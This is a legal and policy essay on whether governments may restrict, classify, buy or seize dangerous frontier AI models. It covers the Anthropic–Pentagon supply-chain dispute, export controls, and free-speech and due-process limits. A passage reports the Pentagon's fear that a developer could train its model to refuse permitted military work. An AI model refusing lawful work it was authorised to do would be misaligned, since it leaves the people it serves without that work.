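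Theft raises a similar problem. If the state thinks Larkfield can't protect its weights, forbidding the company to sell access would leave the main danger in place. It might also weaken security, since Larkfield would have to guard the model without any income from it.

Supporters can extend the restriction to what happens inside the company. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could inspect a test environment before an experiment begins, and under Amodei's plan the government could stop risky training before a dangerous model exists. A regulator could also require stronger security as a condition of keeping the weights. These measures would deal with most cases without a transfer of ownership, but they work only if the developer can meet the conditions. If no company could contain a particular model, restricting its release would not be enough. The state would have to order it deleted,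 or move it to a government facility if officials had good reason to think they could contain it there.

### When control adds up to ownership

The more a regulator supervises what happens inside a company, the less the company controls its own product. In "soft nationalization," a government gains control of an industry through many separate rules instead of buying or seizing it. It might begin by asking for reports, then place inspectors in the laboratories, approve customers, and finally require permission for large training runs. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that no single step in 2026 created a licensing system, but that together the steps amounted to one, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

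Such controls have accumulated at Anthropic, though its shareholders still own the company. After the shutdown, it promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Officials had a say in who received Mythos 5. Wheatley reported that Anthropic also stopped some encryption research at the government's request. Anthropic might have agreed to some of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

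Some people favor restricting release while leaving models in private hands because this could meet most of a state's security aims without the expense and disruption of a takeover. Regulation can also be strict without amounting to ownership. A drug company, for example, needs approval for each new medicine, but it knows the standard in advance, can appeal a refusal, and decides what to research next. A published AI licensing law could leave developers in a similar position.

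An approved customer list that one official can change at any time gives the state a great deal of control over a developer's sales. If the government also decided what the developer could train and how quickly its models could improve, the developer would decide little for itself. Its shareholders would still bear the losses from a model it could not freely sell, and unlike the sellers in a buyout, they would usually receive no compensation.

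## The case against giving the state these powers

Secrecy orders, buyouts and release restrictions all make the government more powerful. Opponents accept that some models may be dangerous, but they argue that a government able to seize or hide the most capable ones could be more dangerous still, because nobody outside it could check how it used them. Officials who misuse a classified model can prosecute an employee who reveals the misuse, whereas a company's staff can go to the press and prosecutors can charge its executives.

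### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Opponents can point to a recent dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat these limits as a security problem. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

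That fall, the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

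On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

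Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the formal finding four days later, relying on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

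More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company feared it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it owned the model. If the state had already bought or seized Claude, officials would have had no contract to negotiate, and the public might never have heard that anyone objected. jhallard imagines a version of Claude that refuses requests it interprets as automated killing or domestic surveillance, and a government that forces the company to train those refusals out. If the state owned the model, officials could order that training without having to force a company to do it.

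### Whether it was retaliation

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public. By then the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

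Lin also found that the statute did not apply. Congress passed it in 2010 to protect military systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage them, and the Pentagon's instructions had described that threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". She wrote that Hegseth was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties.

On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, a 2018 supply chain law. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning on free speech. The majority concluded that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for refusing a term he considered essential, not for its speech. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, that the Pentagon had still given it a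 large contract, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused the term.

The 2018 law is broader than the earlier one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s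 Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree.

The majority's timeline is a good reason to doubt that Hegseth was punishing opinions the Pentagon had tolerated for years. It explains why he would drop Anthropic as a supplier, but not why he told defense contractors to stop buying Claude for work that had nothing to do with the military. The case against these powers doesn't depend on proving retaliation, though, because if the majority is right, an official may lawfully label a company a national security risk for openly insisting on a contract term.

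The June order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have been retaliation, but the evidence is weaker and does not prove it. The order came from the same administration four months after the first dispute, and Anthropic says it gave no specific details of the danger. However, it came from a different department and followed a concrete finding by Amazon's researchers. Officials asked OpenAI to limit a model that same month. Parts of the government had also been cooperating with Anthropic, and news reports in April said the NSA and NASA were deploying Mythos. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

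### Secret control by a president

The Center for American Progress objects that the president now controls model releases without explicit authority from Congress and under rules the White House will not publish. It worries about favoritism as well as punishment. A president could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it an advanced model before an election, while leaving out the Democrats. He could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. He could also refuse to release a model until the company changed what it tells users, and the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI".

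The center argues that this could happen without the public finding out, under this president or a later one, but it doesn't show that any of it has happened. Pressure on one company can also influence others without a new order. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the center thinks OpenAI had both of Anthropic's disputes in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

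But the center would let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily if the law required disclosure and allowed challenges in court. It wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority a president uses. Otherwise an administration could avoid a carefully written AI law by using export controls or a supply chain statute.

### Too many secrets

Even well-meaning officials tend to classify too much. In 1997, a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the US government created too many secrets and kept them too long. It reported about 400,000 new secrets a year at the Top Secret level alone, a label meant for information whose release would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public cannot see. It also argued that excessive secrecy weakens the protection of real secrets,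 because officials stop taking the labels seriously.

The record of appeals also suggests that agencies classify too much. Since the mid-1990s, people who fail to get a document declassified have been able to appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In its first two decades, the panel released additional material from roughly seven in ten of the documents it ruled on. This does not mean that 70 percent of all secrets are unjustified, because people appeal the cases they expect to win, and many of the releases were partial. But the panel's members come from the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies that classify information themselves, so they had the same security concerns as the officials they overruled.

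In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld a government claim of secrecy over a report that no judge in the case had read. In 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security and refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that a court should not insist on seeing a document, even in private, when there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets.

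The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required. It gave no technical details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court rejected their fraud claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have feared revealing facts about the bomber itself. The court's reasoning is a fair defense of the officials' honesty, but it doesn't justify a rule that let the Air Force withhold evidence of its own negligence without a judge reading it.

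Supporters of AI classification can answer that most over-classified documents are routine paperwork, while a panel of experts would examine each dangerous model. They can add that the stakes are higher, so some unnecessary secrecy may be worth accepting. This answer is persuasive for a small number of secrecy orders, but much less so for classification from birth, which would cover work before any expert had looked at it.

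### What outsiders find and fix

Outside researchers often find problems that both the developer and the government have missed. If Fable 5 had been classified, Amazon's researchers would have needed clearance to test it, and the government might not have received the warning it acted on in June. In addition, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could be misused.

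Defenders also lose when the state keeps an ability to itself. The NSA knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Someone obtained the tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it. They would have had more time to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw earlier. A state that took over Larkfield's model would repeatedly face the same temptation to keep flaws secret so it could exploit them.

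Supporters usually reply that the state can give trusted defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but approved lists tend to favor large institutions and might leave out a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Zhang and Henderson see a similar problem for developers. Private talks with officials may work for a few big companies, but smaller ones will need a clear public process as their models become more capable.

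The value of outside access depends on the danger. A software maker can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, so wide testing is useful. But if a model could design a dangerous virus, outside testing might reveal a method of attack long before anyone had a vaccine.

### Controlling materials, targets and conduct

Some critics would leave most knowledge unrestricted and put controls downstream, closer to the harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, policy should perhaps focus more on downstream measures than on restricting information. One such measure is better protection of plutonium, which the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips wanted.

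Governments could guard against biological weapons by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and against cyberattacks by helping hospitals and power companies repair their systems. The police can also arrest people who plan attacks. Unlike seizing one company's model, these measures still work when the attacker uses a foreign model, a stolen copy or no AI at all. They also give officials less reason to read researchers' papers or decide who may use a general-purpose technology.

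The alternatives to these powers depend on finding something to control between the knowledge and the harm. Governments can restrict the plutonium needed for a bomb, but a cyberattack needs only a computer. Repairs can take much longer than an attack, as the slow replacement of vulnerable encryption shows. Criminal law won't stop an attacker who expects to die or lives beyond the reach of the police, and there is no one to deter if a model acts without human direction.

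Downstream controls should therefore come first where they work, and a state that hasn't tried them has a weak case for seizing a model. But these controls don't justify publishing a model that can cause mass harm before anyone can block it. Zhang and Henderson don't claim otherwise, and want the government to set thresholds for models that might reveal nuclear secrets.

### The power of private companies

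Defenders of state control reply that without it, a few executives would decide how people use these models, and that voters can at least remove a president. Hegseth made this argument when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said the president and the American people should decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives".

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. Thayer agrees that national security must not end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit had a similar concern, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it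 from doing permitted work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could not switch off a model the military was already running, but it shaped later versions through training, and the Pentagon would eventually need one of them.

A serious objection to leaving everything to developers is that a company could build its unelected executives' political views into a model that millions of people use. But the dispute between Hegseth and Amodei showed how limited one company's power can be. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who would not ask for a veto, and OpenAI's deal soon proved him right. Competition limits what a single developer can refuse, but it would not protect against a government that classified every developer's most capable models.

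The reply is therefore a good argument for public rules on how companies use their models, including rules against secretly favoring one party or customer. It is a weaker argument for transferring the models to the government, because whoever controls the army and the police would then also hold the power that defenders fear in private hands.

### Testing the safeguards

The proposed safeguards all have precedents, and most of them have failed when the executive branch could control how they worked.

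Expiry dates on secrecy orders do little if the agency that wants secrecy can renew the orders, as defense agencies do with nearly all patent secrecy orders. The Moynihan commission proposed that documents lose their classification after ten years unless the agency specifically renewed it. Ten years is far too long for an AI model, and an independent panel should decide on any renewal instead of the agency. Even a short order can do lasting damage. Lin blocked Anthropic's designation less than four weeks after Hegseth announced it, but contractors had already begun reviewing their use of Claude.

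Judicial review worked quickly in California, where Lin acted 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months, although it had agreed to move faster than usual. It refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, describing what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former judges, retired military officers and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Few of them would have known about the case if it had been secret. A law granting these powers should therefore require the judge to read the evidence, which *Reynolds* discourages, and to rule within a fixed time. It should also define the danger narrowly. The two rulings on Anthropic differed partly because only one of the statutes required an adversary.

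Outside examiners with security clearances could settle some technical disputes sooner. An examiner could have checked within days whether Anthropic had a back door into the Pentagon's systems. But the executive branch grants clearances and can take them away, so examiners would need fixed terms, and someone other than the agency seeking the order should appoint them. They would also need a legal right to take their findings to a judge or to Congress, since they could not speak publicly.

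On their own, reports to Congress are the weakest of these protections. The 2010 supply chain law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He notified the committees, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that his letters did not describe any alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress overturn a restriction, but a president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. A safer rule would end longer restrictions automatically unless Congress votes to continue them.

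Banning the state from using a model it suppresses would remove much of the temptation to seize one. Officials who could not use Larkfield's model for spying would have less reason to exaggerate its danger. A complete ban would go too far, because the state may need to run the model to test it, and hospitals would benefit if someone used it to find flaws in their software. The law could allow those uses if officials promptly reported each flaw to the software's maker. The ban would be hard to enforce, because officials could run a copy in secret. Deleting the weights is the surest way to prevent misuse. If the state has a good reason to keep them, an independent custodian should hold them and record every use.

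Officials who want exclusive use of a model for defense or attack would not accept this ban. Congress would then have to decide whether to give them a new weapon, which is different from deciding whether to remove a danger.

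## Whether governments have the legal authority

US officials have strong powers over exports and government-owned information, but much weaker powers over a model that a private company trained with its own money and keeps on its own servers. Congress could close most of this gap with a new law. Research papers would be the hardest to restrict, because a court might strike down a ban on publishing them even if Congress had clearly authorized it.

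### Acting without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers gave notice of a national strike. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman believed a strike would immediately endanger national defense because nearly all weapons need steel. Hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the mills. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for condemning property, but the government considered it too slow and relied on the president's own constitutional powers. The steel companies sued. Less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to seize the mills.

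Judges still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is hard to predict. A president's power is weakest when he or she acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Jackson thought Truman had done this, since Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and to take property.

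A president who seized Larkfield's model without a statute would at best be in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power to act. Congress has said little about AI models, but it has passed detailed secrecy laws for nuclear data and patent applications, and a judge could infer that it chose not to authorize more.

The president could look for authority in an older, vaguer law. The major questions doctrine makes this harder, because it requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court most recently considered the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). It held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats, did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine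 has no exception for emergency laws, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply divided over the doctrine.

A president who used an old emergency law to license every advanced AI model would probably lose in court, even if the justices disagreed about why. The ruling is less useful to a company fighting an export ban, because it rested on the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports.

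An order can also have its intended effect before a court overturns it. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That was more than ten months after Trump announced the broadest of them. If an illegal order kept a model off the market for that long, the developer could win in court and still lose most of the model's value.

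### Seizing or buying a model

The Defense Production Act is the law that officials mention most often when they want something from an AI company. Congress passed it in 1950 with seven parts, including the power to requisition property that Truman's government found too slow. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, describe the three parts that remain:

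- Title I lets the president require companies to put certain contracts first, and allocate resources for national defense.
- Title III provides subsidies and other financial incentives.
- Title VII lets the president demand information from industry and approve voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law.

Under Title I, the Pentagon could order access to Larkfield's model and insist that Larkfield serve it before other customers. It is less clear that the Pentagon could demand a version Larkfield doesn't sell, as Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. Title I is also a poor basis for shelving a model, because its purpose is to get the government what it needs. Officials might be able to use its allocation power to divert computing chips from a dangerous training run, but no court has approved this.

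Title VII would be more useful for finding dangerous models than for taking them. By January 2024, the Biden administration was using it to make developers report safety tests and security measures. Critics said the Act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues doubted that argument, which no one had tested in court when they wrote. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one. Title VII may therefore already provide a legal basis for the duty to report dangerous test results that any workable AI secrecy order would need. That basis would be insecure because the Act is temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, and the powers depend on Congress continuing to extend them.

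Two other laws come closer to allowing seizure. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think this might include computers and servers, but consider its use unlikely. Congress wrote the section with radio transmitters in mind, so a president who used it to seize a data center would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The Selective Service Act, the law behind the military draft, lets the president order supplies for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. If a court accepted that software is a military supply, this law could help a president get exclusive use of a model, but not have it deleted.

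Congress could pass a law letting the federal government take dangerous models without their owners' consent, and the Constitution would allow it as long as the government took them for a public purpose and paid just compensation. But the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would prevent the government from forcing Larkfield's sixty employees to keep working on the model.

A negotiated purchase raises the fewest legal problems. Agencies can already sign contracts, but they can spend only money Congress has provided, and a purchase costing billions would almost certainly need a specific vote. Consent also makes restrictions on speech easier to defend. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review and let the government collect the profits from a book he had published without permission. Larkfield's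 researchers could similarly agree to keep the model's training methods secret as part of a sale. A statute that imposed the same secrecy on researchers without their consent would be much easier to challenge.

### Making a model secret

The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. This would include a model it bought from the developer. The order also covers the government's own findings, so the NSA can classify the results of its tests on a private model.

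It is harder to say whether the government could classify a model that a company such as Larkfield lends to government testers before release. The testers would hold a copy of the weights, but the executive order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. No agency originated Larkfield's weights, so lending a copy to the NSA probably would not make them classifiable. Larkfield might still be unable to discuss its own model freely if it had agreed to keep the NSA's results secret in order to see them.

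A president could rewrite the executive order to cover private models. But the president's authority over classified information comes mainly from running the government and commanding the armed forces, so a rule binding a company with no government contract or security clearance would need a statute, for the same reason Truman needed one to seize the steel mills.

The two existing statutes that let the government impose secrecy on private parties cover only nuclear information and patent applications. Congress could extend either approach to AI, but the First Amendment would be a bigger obstacle than it has been for patents. The government can argue that secrecy is a condition of applying for a patent monopoly, but that argument wouldn't apply to a developer that relies on trade secrets and hasn't sought one.

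### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first use of export law to control access to an AI model. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

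*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates a model's weights from its outputs and from access to it. The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. If Larkfield sent them to an office in Canada, that would be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, the department can also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign. A Canadian engineer on a work visa who handled the weights in Larkfield's California office would probably need a license.

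Larkfield's customers receive only answers to their prompts. Answering a prompt would be a deemed export only if it counted as a "release" of technology, a reading that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and neither is a brief look at an item that doesn't reveal the technology underneath. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

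The department's best reply is that customers could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of slow and difficult extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release.

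The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than recovering source code, and American developers have accused foreign competitors of doing it on a large scale. But distillation requires a very large number of queries, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use or suspicious accounts better than a ban on ordinary foreign users such as lawyers and nurses.

Rozenshtein offers the government another theory, based on outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some cyberattack tools. If Larkfield's model wrote the working parts of such a tool for a foreign customer, that answer might itself be an export. This theory is stronger because the customer does receive the answer. But it supports blocking dangerous answers, so a total ban would require evidence that the developer's filters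 don't work. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Anthropic's filters worked. According to the Harvard essay, Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. The letter named the two models but no controlled items that they could help produce.

He also cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but he applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. Another provision he cited, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better, but it applies only if access to a model counts as an export.

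In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because export law had not traditionally covered online software. The vote counts against the department's claim that it already had the power, though one chamber's vote doesn't settle what the 2018 law means. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay's assessment was more skeptical. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

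Export law may also exempt developers that have released their model weights to everyone, while those that sell supervised access have to dispute the rules with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The regulations exclude software that is already widely available to the public. A Biden administration rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but it never took full effect, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

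The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a limited alternative. It covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad, and the law covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it would not let officials stop Larkfield from serving American hospitals. In peacetime, it also lets the government freeze property but not take ownership of it.

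The Berman Amendment also prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. A chatbot's answers look much like informational materials. It is less clear that working attack code qualifies, because its buyer wants to run it more than to read it. The Export Control Reform Act has no such exception, which may be why Lutnick preferred it.

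### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order on June 23. Its product ran on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion told a federal court in Washington that the shutdown was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block during the case. Anthropic did not join the suit. The shutdown had also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models.

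Rasser quotes Legion's central claim, that the order exceeded every law "on which it could conceivably" rest. Legion had reason to argue so broadly because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that Lutnick had no authority at all or that he violated the Constitution, not just that he acted unreasonably. Legion also argued that Fable's outputs are protected informational materials.

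The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left for them to order, but they sometimes let it continue if the government could easily repeat what it did. Lutnick reserved the power to bring the controls back, so Legion can argue that the case should continue. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits, and in late July Rasser still described the question as unsettled. The government could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would have no precedent to rely on.

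### When the state may stop publication

In June 1971, *The New York Times* began publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that a former analyst, Daniel Ellsberg, had leaked. The Nixon administration persuaded a court to stop the series temporarily, then tried to stop *The Washington Post* too. On June 30, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. It said that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption against its validity, which the government had not overcome.

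Every justice wrote separately, so the exact test is uncertain. The most influential version is Justice Potter Stewart's, which would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Thurgood Marshall emphasized, as the Court had in the steel mills case, that Congress had declined to give the president this power. A statute therefore strengthens the government's position. When a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen bomb article eight years later, he could point to the Atomic Energy Act.

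Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would have to meet Stewart's test, which would be difficult for most papers. A more efficient training method might contribute to a disaster in three years, after other people had improved it, bought chips and built something dangerous. The damage might be irreparable, but it would be neither direct nor immediate. A paper that revealed how to break the encryption protecting banks would be much more likely to meet the test, since criminals could use it the same week.

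Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a system that reviews models before release, which they call an administrative prior restraint. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such boards only if they decided quickly, a judge promptly reviewed the decision, and the censor had the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. The administration's August framework would do badly on this test if a court applied it, because the standard is secret and outsiders know of no way to appeal.

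### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment restricts controls on model weights only if weights count as speech. The nearest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its code with a paper about it. Federal rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required an export license. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules kept him from teaching or discussing his own work. A district court ruled that his code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed.

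The panel based its decision on source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher argue that its reasoning excludes object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The ruling isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Two years later, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

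Model weights resemble object code more than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author meant. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), two years before the Anthropic order, reasoning that weights work mainly as machine-readable instructions.

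The opposing view focuses on what the model produces. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and that courts should apply their strictest test to laws restricting them. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' established right to receive information from any source and companies' established right to editorial control, which it takes to include choosing training data and deciding what a model will refuse to discuss.

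These arguments are persuasive against a law that punished a chatbot for its political opinions, but weaker against one that stopped Larkfield from releasing a model file that can be used to break into a power grid. Officials would have the same reason to restrict that file even if the model never produced a readable sentence. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes that a chatbot's answers are messages from one human to another, but accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

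Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for Congress, because a public standard and a prompt hearing are small burdens compared with the risk that a court strikes down the whole law years after developers have come to depend on it.

A research paper is much better protected under either theory, because it is an explanation written for other people, who have to understand it before anyone can use it. This is a serious problem for supporters of classification. Their most persuasive case was for hiding methods that sharply cut the computing needed to build a dangerous model, and researchers describe those methods in papers. A ban on releasing one company's weights would be easier to defend in court, but those weights may be out of date within a year.

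### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution also forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means giving the owner an explanation and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to licensing, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company already selling a model has a stronger claim than one seeking permission to start.

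The duty applies even in national security cases. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The court did not make the government reveal classified evidence or reverse its decision. By that standard, an emergency order against a dangerous model could probably take effect before a hearing if one followed soon afterwards, but a letter that never explained the danger would be harder to defend.

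### Powers in other countries

British law makes emergency seizure easier. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers facing a serious threat to human welfare or national security can make temporary regulations that allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. This could include ordering a company to delete a model. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can overturn the regulations but not an Act of Parliament, so a permanent law on AI models would face fewer obstacles than in the United States.

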